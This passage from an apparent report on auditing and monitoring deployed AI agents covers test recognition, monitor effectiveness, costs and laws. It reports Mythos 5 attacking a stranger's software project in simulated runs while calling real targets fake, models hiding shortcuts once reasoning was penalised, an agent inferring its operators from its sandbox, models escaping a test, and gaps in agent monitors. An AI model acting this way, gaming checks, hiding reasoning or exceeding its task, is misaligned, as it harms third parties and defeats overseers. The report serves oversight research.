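A larger sample doesn't help, because it only narrows the estimated range around the wrong defect rate. With 3,000 cases and 33 failures, auditors would put the rate between about 0.7% and 1.5%, which excludes the true value.

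The audit's error can lead a company to skip checks that would save it money. If a perfect check costs 15 cents a request and an escaped defect costs $10, checking every request is worthwhile when the defect rate is above 1.5%. Suppose the audit finds a rate below that, but the true rate is 2%. A company that trusts the audit won't check requests, and will lose an average of 20 cents a request to defects. That is 5 cents more than the checks would have cost, or $50,000 a month at a million requests a month.

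The formula assumes that the model never mistakes real work for a test. If it does so in a share b of real requests, the defect rate for customers is d(1 − bs), and the audit understates this rate by ds(a − b). A model that suspected a test 96% of the time, in both audits and real work, would behave no worse with customers than with auditors. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real work as well as in tests.

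Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. In one such test, part of the work behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic's figure for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

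A model can also consider a possibility without concluding that it is true, and neither shows that the model changed its behaviour. If s is zero, a recognition rate of 96% does not harm the audit.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI investigated a real incident from July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project during a cybersecurity test. They built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often eight models would go after targets outside their task. They had to ask whether the models had failed less often because they recognised the scenarios as tests.

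Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't say with confidence whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the explanation.

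The formula gives some reason to think that recognition doesn't fully explain the drop from 60% to 0.3%. For recognition alone to produce that drop, the product *as* would have to be 0.995, so Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise practically every scenario and behave well in all of them. If it recognised 90%, it would still attack in at least 6% of runs unless something else had improved too.

That argument depends on knowing a, which is hard to measure. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted those answers, or the model may have detected the test more often than its written reasoning showed.

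A company could try to estimate s by comparing the cases in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't. In the audit of 3,000 cases, it might find 27 failures in the 2,700 cases with voiced suspicion and six in the other 300. Dividing the first failure rate, 1%, by the second, 2%, gives the right answer of 0.5. But with only six failures, the second rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The cases without voiced suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as being easier.

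A low failure rate can also result from practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but the main reason in its written reasoning was such obstacles, including steps it expected to fail. An agent with more ability or wider permissions might not face them, so GPT-5.5's zero rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the zero rate for Opus 5.5, which mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

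### When the model thinks the target is fake

An audit can also overstate the failure rate when a model recognises the test, because the model may do things to targets it treats as imaginary that it would not do to real people. In the formula, s is then negative. If the true failure rate is 2% and failures rise by half in the 90% of cases that the model recognises, the audit measures 2.9%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to interpret. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so its real-world rate could be much lower. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still outside its assigned task, even within the simulation.

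In the original incident, Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters. To test this excuse directly, the researchers cut off the record of that session just before the attack. Long-running agents periodically summarise their earlier work so that they don't have to reread all of it, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

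After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

An explicit section telling it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

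The replay is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model said the test was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. They think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning, because its invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

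The replay doesn't show that s is zero in general. It changed the evidence about whether the target was real, which is a separate question from whether somebody was testing the model's conduct. Opus 5.5 more often voiced the suspicion that its conduct was being tested, and the researchers concluded from its transcripts that this suspicion generally led models not to attack. The replay was also a simulation, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. All the tasks were cybersecurity challenges, so a customer service agent could behave quite differently.

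### Training against the monitor

Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, because this text may reveal a plan before the model carries it out. But if a developer penalises the model during training for what the text contains, the model can reduce the penalty either by stopping the behaviour the text describes or by leaving it out of the text. Training rewards both changes equally.

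Google ran into this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good score without doing the task properly, was applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the detailed figures in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

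Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentioned and no others, and the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, its record would look like this.

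| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Caught by the monitor | 89 | 80 |
| Missed by the monitor | 11 | 46 |
| Effectiveness | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The model takes more shortcuts than before, and four times as many go undetected. Because the number of alerts falls by about 10%, a company that watched only the alerts would think the model had improved slightly. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would show an even larger apparent improvement.

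The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, but there is decent evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the amount of shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A company that deploys an agent can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it trains the agent to avoid its monitor's flags, it should expect the monitor's effectiveness to change. It then needs new labels from a source that played no part in the training.

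### Other ways the signal weakens

Reasoning text is most useful to a monitor when the model can't do the task without writing it, but models are becoming less dependent on it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK tests, describes an experiment in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

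Awareness of monitoring may also lead models to write less reasoning. According to the same article, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about the monitor. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning included a remark that evaluators were reading it.

A monitor can also be misled by extensive but wrong reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitor Anthropic ran on past sessions would probably not have flagged Claude's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. For this reason, auto mode, the coding monitor described earlier, works without the agent's explanations, which means it can't use an honest admission either.

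*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

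Most companies rent their models and can't investigate any of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish five indicators, including how faithful the reasoning text is and how well monitors detect bad behaviour from it. At least one leading developer has already disclosed each of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside a developer could test whether the reasoning remains a reliable signal.

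### Which regime is more exposed

An audit is most likely to mislead when its test cases differ noticeably from real use, because the model can detect them. A monitor examines real requests, so there are no artificial cases to detect, and any improvement in behaviour that the monitor causes also benefits customers. If a model behaves better because of an audit, the improvement ends with the test, so the audit overstates how well the model behaves in real use.

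The monitor's readings can drift away from the AI's behaviour even when the requests don't change. Training can cause this, and so can switching to a model that needs less written reasoning. Monitors that check results are less exposed to this than those that check reasoning. For example, if an agent issues refunds, a monitor can check the payment against the order without relying on what the agent wrote about it.

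The two weaknesses show up differently in the data. If an audit reports a defect rate of 1.1% and a monitor with an effectiveness of 0.8 catches faulty results in 1.6% of real requests, the true rate is about 2%. One possible explanation for the gap is that the system recognised the audit's tests. A monitor that has lost the signal it relies on raises few alerts, and there are many failures among the outputs it passed. Both comparisons require somebody to confirm failures independently, and the first also requires a recent estimate of the monitor's effectiveness.

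### Tests built from real use

The simplest way to keep a model from recognising a test is to grade its past conversations. The requests were real, so a and b are the same and no correction is needed. But this only works for a model already in use, and it finds failures after they have reached customers.

A developer can test a new model before release by replaying old requests. OpenAI described one such method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). It takes real conversations without identifying details, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. The new model sees what a customer actually wrote, including the typing errors and gaps in context that test writers tend not to reproduce.

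This is only a partial remedy, particularly for agents. A replayed agent can't be allowed to issue a second refund or delete a real file, so another program has to imitate its tools, and the imitation can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Although the UK replay started from a genuine session, GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of that part of their results.

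An AI system can learn as much about its situation from its computing environment as from the request it receives. In April 2026, an entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* described an agent placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on the Institute's research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

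Replayed customer requests, like any random sample, miss very rare failures, and they can't include a dangerous situation that no customer has yet caused. Auditors still need staged tests for these cases, but staged tests are the easiest for a model to recognise. A reasonable check is to run both kinds of test on the same type of task. If a model fails 2% of replayed refund requests and 0.5% of invented ones, the invented ones are either easier or recognisable as tests, and the company shouldn't use the 0.5% to decide how much to check.

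### Why fines and surprise visits work less well on models

In the inspection game, a company obeys the rules because the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking them. A model doesn't pay fines or keep profits, so a developer's closest equivalent to a penalty is training, which changes the model instead of giving it a reason to be careful. In Google's run, the penalty reduced how often the model talked about shortcuts but not how often it took them.

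Deterrence also requires decision-makers to act on what they know about the consequences. Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. A plain prohibition affected its behavior far more than evidence of harm did, which is a reason to give agents explicit limits and enforce them with permissions. For example, an agent without permission to issue refunds above $500 can't issue one, whether or not it infers that it is being tested.

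Random timing fails for a different reason, which is that a model can recognize an artificial-looking test without knowing the audit date. Surprise visits work on a company because it can't tell an audit day from any other day until the inspector arrives. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a model is a test, and 90% of tests have some feature that only 1% of real requests have. Only about one in 9,900 requests without that feature is then a test, however unpredictable the schedule. To get the benefit of surprise, auditors have to make tests resemble real requests, which is much harder than picking random dates.

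Fines can still influence the company that develops or deploys the model. Without outside pressure, that company has little reason to look for evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises tests makes its audit results look better. If a regulator accepts an audit without asking how often the model showed signs of detecting a test, the company benefits from not checking.

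## Using both regimes: designs, costs and legal requirements

A company can run a monitor on every request and also pay for audits that measure what the monitor misses. Together they catch more than either does alone, but the gain is smaller if both miss the same cases. Several companies and researchers have designed ways to combine them, and a few have measured or simulated the costs.

### How much two checks catch together

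In the factory model, a plant can use monitoring and inspection at once. Monitoring prevents a share e_m of defects, and inspection removes a share e_i of the rest. If a defect that gets past the monitor is no harder for the inspector than any other, the share that escapes both is

(1 − e_i)(1 − e_m).

With an effectiveness of 0.8 each, this gives the 4% mentioned earlier, against 20% if both checks miss exactly the same defects.

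Real pairs of checks probably fall in between. Suppose both checks always miss a certain share of the defects, and their misses are independent on the rest. Each still catches 80% overall.

| Defects that neither check can find | Defects that escape both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% |

A shared blind spot of only 5% nearly doubles the number of defects that escape both checks. It also makes the second check less valuable. If 1% of an agent's tasks fail and an escaped defect costs $50, the first check leaves an average loss of 10 cents a task. An independent second check saves 8 cents of that, but one that shares a 10% blind spot with the first saves about 4.4 cents. At 5 cents a task, the company should buy the independent check but not the one with the shared blind spot.

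A company can test for overlap by running both checks on the same 100 known failures. Independent checks would both miss about four of them. If they both miss 11, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test cannot measure overlap on kinds of failure that nobody has found yet, where a shared blind spot does the most harm. Two monitors that read the same written reasoning are likely to have a blind spot in common, while a monitor that reads the reasoning and one that compares the payment with the order probably overlap less.

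The formula applies when both checks examine every output. A periodic audit examines too few outputs to remove many defects, but in a combined system auditors can find out why the monitor's readings have changed and measure what the monitor misses.

### Audits that an alarm sets off

In the simplest combination, a rise in the monitor's flags triggers an extra audit. For the agent with a million requests a month and a defect rate of 1%, a monitor that catches 80% of faulty replies and flags 1% of sound ones raises about 590 flags on a normal day. If the defect rate doubles, the number rises to about 850, far outside the usual daily variation, so the company can notice the change without reading every flagged reply. It can then draw a fresh sample of conversations, have experts grade it, and repair the agent if they confirm the rise.

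The design can save a good deal of money. In the earlier example, an agent had one sudden fault a year, which cost $10,000 a week until fixed, and an audit cost $3,000. With scheduled audits alone, the best interval was 5.6 weeks, and faults and audits together cost about $56,000 a year. If four in five faults set off an alarm, and the extra audit leads to a repair within half a week, scheduled audits have to catch only the remaining fifth. The best interval then grows to about 12.5 weeks, and the yearly cost falls to about $31,000, not counting the monitor.

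False alarms reduce the saving. Each one triggers another $3,000 audit, so about eight a year would cancel the saving. The scheduled audits are still necessary, because a fault that the monitor can't recognise leaves the number of flags at about 590. To find such a fault, the scheduled audit has to use a different method from the monitor's, so the same AI model would be a poor choice for grading the sample.

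Known updates can also trigger an audit, but as the earlier arithmetic showed, this is worthwhile only if updates go wrong often enough.

### The cost of four monitoring strategies at a delivery company

*MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2025) compared the costs of several strategies on real data from Stuart, a delivery company that forecasts demand in 32 areas of London for each 15-minute interval. Its forecasting models become less accurate as demand changes, so someone has to decide when to retrain them.

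For each area, the automated strategy compares each day's forecast errors with a reference set of earlier errors. If a standard statistical test finds no difference, the new errors are added to the reference set. If the test finds a difference, the new errors replace the reference set, and an engineer gets an alert and decides whether to retrain the model. The researchers tested this strategy and the alternatives by replaying data from August 2019 to March 2021.

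| Strategy | Average forecast error | Engineer's hours a month | Labour cost a month | Computing cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 42.4% | 0.1 | $5 | under $10 |
| Retrain every six months | 30.5% | 0.3 | $16 | under $10 |
| Retrain when the error passes 30% | 28.6% | 13.2 | $856 | $230 |
| No model: repeat last week's demand | 28.3% | 0 | $0 | under $1 |
| Automated test, then an engineer decides | 25.4% | 12.0 | $775 | $207 |
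| Retrain every day | 23.0% | 49.0 | $3,173 | $1,114 |

Retraining every six months did worse than having no model. The fixed 30% threshold also did worse, and it took more work than the automated test. An engineer running the same test by hand would have needed about 60 hours a month instead of 12.

Labour makes up nearly all of the cost. The automated test requires about $9,300 of labour a year and $207 of computing. Hu and colleagues consider daily retraining too expensive for a platform with thousands of forecasts to maintain. For these 32 areas, daily retraining would cost about $2,500 a month more than the automated test and reduce the error by 2.4 percentage points. They don't assign a dollar cost to forecast errors, so the study can't show which strategy is cheapest overall.

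The researchers timed only the version that an engineer runs by hand. They calculated the other hours from industry estimates of one minute to check an alert and three minutes to test a retrained model, and they used a fixed rule in place of the engineer's judgement.

The largest difference between the delivery company and an AI agent's operator is that the company learns the right answer for free. By the end of the next day, it knows how many parcels people sent, whereas the operator has to pay someone to find out whether a reply was wrong. The statistical test's false alarm rate is set to 5%, so 32 areas would produce an average of 1.6 false alerts a day even if demand never changed. The delivery company can ignore this because each alert takes only a minute. If each one set off a $3,000 audit, the false alerts would cost almost $5,000 a day. An operator that audits after every alert therefore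 needs a much stricter threshold than the delivery company does.

### Reviewing what the monitor passed

A monitor's miss rate can't be calculated from its alerts alone, so somebody has to grade a random sample of the replies it did not flag. In the running example, the monitor catches 8,000 faulty replies a month and misses 2,000 among about 982,000 unflagged replies. If experts review 3,000 of the unflagged replies at random, they will find about six faulty ones. Scaling up from six gives an estimate of about 2,000 misses and an effectiveness of 0.8. But with so few found, the true number of misses could be from about 700 to 4,300, and the effectiveness from 0.65 to 0.92. Reviewing ten times as many replies would narrow the range for effectiveness to between 0.76 and 0.84.

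Pinterest has a cheaper way to look for rare faults. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Every day, the company draws a random sample of content. An item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from the company's safety models, but even items with low scores have some chance. The company then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the estimate.

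The same approach would work for an agent's unflagged replies, using the monitor's score to decide how heavily to sample them. The gain depends on how many of the misses have high scores. If 60% of them are among the 5% of unflagged replies with the highest scores, the best split of 3,000 reviews between that group and the rest gives an estimate as precise as about 4,800 reviews chosen at random. If 90% are in that group, it is as precise as about 11,000. Faults in the monitor's blind spot get low scores, though, so the company can't leave low-scoring replies out of the sample.

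A language model labels Pinterest's sample, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. This takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. The system has run daily for more than a year. Its estimates correlate only weakly with user reports, which is a reason not to rely on complaints.

Labelling errors matter more when faults are rare. Let r be the share of real violations that the labeller recognises (in this formula only), and f the share of acceptable items that it wrongly marks as violations. If the true rate is 0.1%, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1%, the measured rate comes out at 0.19%, because about half of the apparent violations are false. If the company knows r and f, it can correct for this:

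true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate r and f from a sample drawn the same way as the main one, because easy test cases would make the labeller look more accurate than it is. When the measured rate jumps, the team labels the same items again and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

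An agent's operator would face the same problem. If reviewers wrongly fail one sound reply in 1,000, they will report about nine faults in the 3,000 unflagged replies instead of six, and the monitor will appear to catch 73% of faults. A second expert can easily correct this by re-reading the nine. Faults that reviewers miss are harder to correct. If reviewers recognise only 54% of the faults in the unflagged replies, the same rate as in the study of people checking a web agent, the monitor will appear to catch 88%.

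Random review also assumes that the sample is drawn from all of the agent's work. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the monitoring system for Anthropic's internal agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR also found that the system did not monitor calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. A sample drawn only from the monitor's records would have missed these cases. The company therefore needs an independent count of what its agents did, such as the computing bill or the payment log, to compare with the monitor's records.

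### Auditing releases that skipped a live test

A similar gap appears when a company uses a test score to decide which updates to release. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a team that improves an AI support agent. The team could test each change in a live experiment, giving some customers the new version and others the old. To save time, it releases changes that score very well on a set of test cases, drops those that score very badly, and runs experiments only on the rest.

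Once the team adopts this rule, it stops learning whether high-scoring changes help customers. To find out, it can choose some of those changes at random and run the experiment anyway, alongside the release.

Schultzberg simulated what happens if changes begin to raise the test score without helping customers. In each period, the team considers 150 changes and releases about 19 without an experiment. The rule is supposed to ensure that at most 10% of the released changes fail to help. Once the test score becomes misleading, 31% fail to help, or about six a period.

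| | No random audits | 40% of untested releases audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the team detects the break | 1.7% | 96% |
| Runs with a false alarm before the break | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Harmful releases after the break | 59 | 23 |

Without random audits, the team watches only the experiments on middling scores, where little has changed. Random audits typically let it notice the break three and a half periods after it happens. The 40% audit rate applies only to releases that would otherwise have skipped an experiment, so it adds about eight experiments for every 150 changes considered.

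These results are all simulated, and Schultzberg chose the size and type of the break. A smaller break would take longer to find. The paper's only real data come from 183 headline experiments on the news site Upworthy. An AI judge's ratings of how informative the headlines were explained about 2% of the variation in their effect on clicks, so under the rule, every change would have gone to a live experiment. The weak link isn't surprising, since informativeness and clicks are different things, but it shows that precise test scores can be nearly useless for predicting what users will do.

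The audits also have to measure customer outcomes, because adding test cases doesn't remove a judge's bias. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because the style has changed. A real improvement of two percentage points then looks like a decline of a quarter of a point.

### Letting cheap signals decide when to pay

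An operator sees every request for free but has to pay for labels, which are verdicts on whether a reply was right. It can use changes in the requests to decide when to buy more labels, as in *MLDemon*, a 2022 method by Ginart, Zhang and Zou. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how much time the free signal can save.

Suppose the operator normally labels a share b of requests. The error rate then rises to r, above the highest acceptable rate, τ (tau). The operator wants false alarms to be rare, so it allows a chance of at most m/A of a false alarm in the first m requests. If it decides when to buy labels only from earlier labels, then for small b the worst-case delay before detection is at least about

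ln(A)/h(r) + 1/b requests,

where h(r) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

The first term is the time needed to collect enough evidence even if the operator labels everything. It is longer when r is only slightly above τ. The second term is the wait for the next label. If the operator labels one request in 100, nobody can see the effect of a fault that begins just after a label until about 100 requests later.

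If the harmful change also alters the requests, the operator can avoid the second term. It compares the latest block of requests with normal ones and, if they differ, labels everything in the next block. It still decides whether to raise the alarm based only on the labels, because unusual requests may be harmless.

In Cao's simulations, this method took about 1,300 requests to detect a rise in the error rate from 7% to 14%, however small the budget for labels. Of the 12 methods that didn't use the free signal, the fastest took 4,692 requests with the largest budget and 20,601 with the smallest. Their extra delay was more than 30 times 1/b, so the formula's minimum understates the delay in practice.

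At a million requests a month, 1,300 requests arrive in about an hour and 20,601 in about 15 hours. Both are much faster than a quarterly audit if the labels come back immediately. An agent with 10,000 requests a month needs about four days to reach 1,300 requests and two months to reach 20,601, so the free signal is worth more to a small operator.

Cao also tested models that predict people's income and travel time from US census data. Each model was trained on data from Californians, and Cao then applied it to people from another state. When this switch raised the error rate, the free signal again sped up detection by a factor of 3.4 to 19.5. The tests also exposed two weaknesses.

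- The error rate can rise while the inputs stay the same. With the smallest budget on the travel task, the method that relied on the free signal missed such a rise in all 500 runs, even after 200,000 cases. A method that used only labels missed it in two. Splitting the budget between the two methods reduced the misses to 49.

- The inputs can change harmlessly. The income model was actually more accurate in Washington, DC, than in California, with an error rate of 14.9% instead of 17.1%. But the people differed from Californians, so the method bought more than 99.7% of the labels there.

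The second weakness could be very expensive. At $1 a label and one label per 100 requests, an agent with a million requests a month normally needs $10,000 of labels. If a marketing campaign brought in a new kind of customer, the monthly bill could rise to nearly $1 million. The budget in Cao's method applies only to normal traffic, so an operator would have to add a spending cap, but the delays were measured without one.

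### Matching the frequency to the speed of change

Three proposals for the leading AI developers recommend checking different parts of the company at different frequencies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers auditors who work for the company but report to its board. The other two proposals consider checks by outsiders.

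| Proposal | Governance and safety procedures | Releases and incidents | Live behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Every 6 to 12 months | A review after each major change | Continuous automated monitoring |
| Gomez and colleagues | Every year | An unscheduled review taking 6 to 8 weeks, or quarterly audits after serious incidents | Continuous automated checks of controls such as access and logging |
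| *Embedded Assessments* | Continuous, with public reports at least quarterly | A targeted investigation | Evaluators inside the company test its monitors |

The first two proposals follow the same reasoning. Rules about who may approve a release change slowly, so an annual audit of them stays valid for a long time. Tests of a model's safeguards go out of date sooner because users quickly find new ways around them. This ordering is plausible, but neither proposal measures how fast any of these changes happen. Gomez and colleagues rate the speed at which findings go out of date only as high, medium or low.

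Their unscheduled review may also be too slow for its purpose. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a review of six to eight weeks would take up between 38% and 51% of the time until the next release. More frequent audits would leave the safety staff who answer auditors' questions less time for safety work. Automated checks reduce that burden, but engineers have to build them and someone has to verify that they work.

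*Frontier AI Auditing* would also attach conditions to each certificate, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. This would prevent an audit from remaining valid on paper for a year after the provider had replaced the model. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If every edit to the instructions counted, a company that edits them daily would never hold a valid certificate. A change that nobody recorded, like the largest shift in the interviewing agent Zara, would also not trigger a downgrade.

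### The price of continuous access

*Embedded Assessments* describes the most extensive design, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. It gives no dollar cost, but the developer has to provide vetting, equipment, supervised workspaces, and the time of its engineers and lawyers. The burden on evaluators may be heavier, because few organisations can do this work and staff placed inside one developer cannot test another's models before release.

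In return, the developer may get an investigation that starts sooner after an incident. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed its model development for a time and reported "great cost and delays". METR and the research group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators already in place, with access agreed in advance, could have started sooner.

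Close and continuous access can also threaten evaluators' independence. Even if their fee doesn't depend on the result, they may fear losing future work or access if they report bad news. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Auditors may be unable to stay below this limit because there are so few leading developers. An auditor with five such clients and no others would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for urgent work on ways to fund auditors independently of the companies they audit.

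*Embedded Assessments* would let evaluators control their reports and let developers remove only sensitive information. But it also mentions contracts that let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. Such a clause would bias the public record, because developers with bad results would have the most reason to use it.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far combined fixed intervals with reports after an incident.

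Illinois's SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments*, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, reports that the audits start in 2028 and that Illinois is the first state to require them. The developer hires the auditor, so the auditor still depends on the company it audits. An annual interval is reasonable for checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it would be far too long for measuring how often a deployed agent fails.

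California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". California and New York also require reports of serious incidents. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California allows 15 days for such a report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million.

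A duty to report incidents costs the developer little until something goes wrong, but by then someone else has already been harmed. It also works only if the developer notices the incident, which depends on monitoring that the rule doesn't provide.

The European Union comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring. Article 72 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, at their own expense. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). For the largest general-purpose models, a separate code of practice asks developers to make somebody responsible for assurance and report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues point out that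 companies can choose what form that assurance takes.

None of these rules ties the interval between checks to measured drift. California's "reasonable schedule" would let a developer justify an interval that way, and Article 72 would produce some of the data needed. But to set such an interval, a regulator would first need a reliable estimate of how fast the system changes. For Zara, five months of expert reviews gave an estimate of anywhere from one to 21 weeks before an evaluation went out of date.

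The state laws also apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. They don't cover a retailer that rents one of those models to approve refunds, so the retailer decides how often to check the model and pays for the checks.
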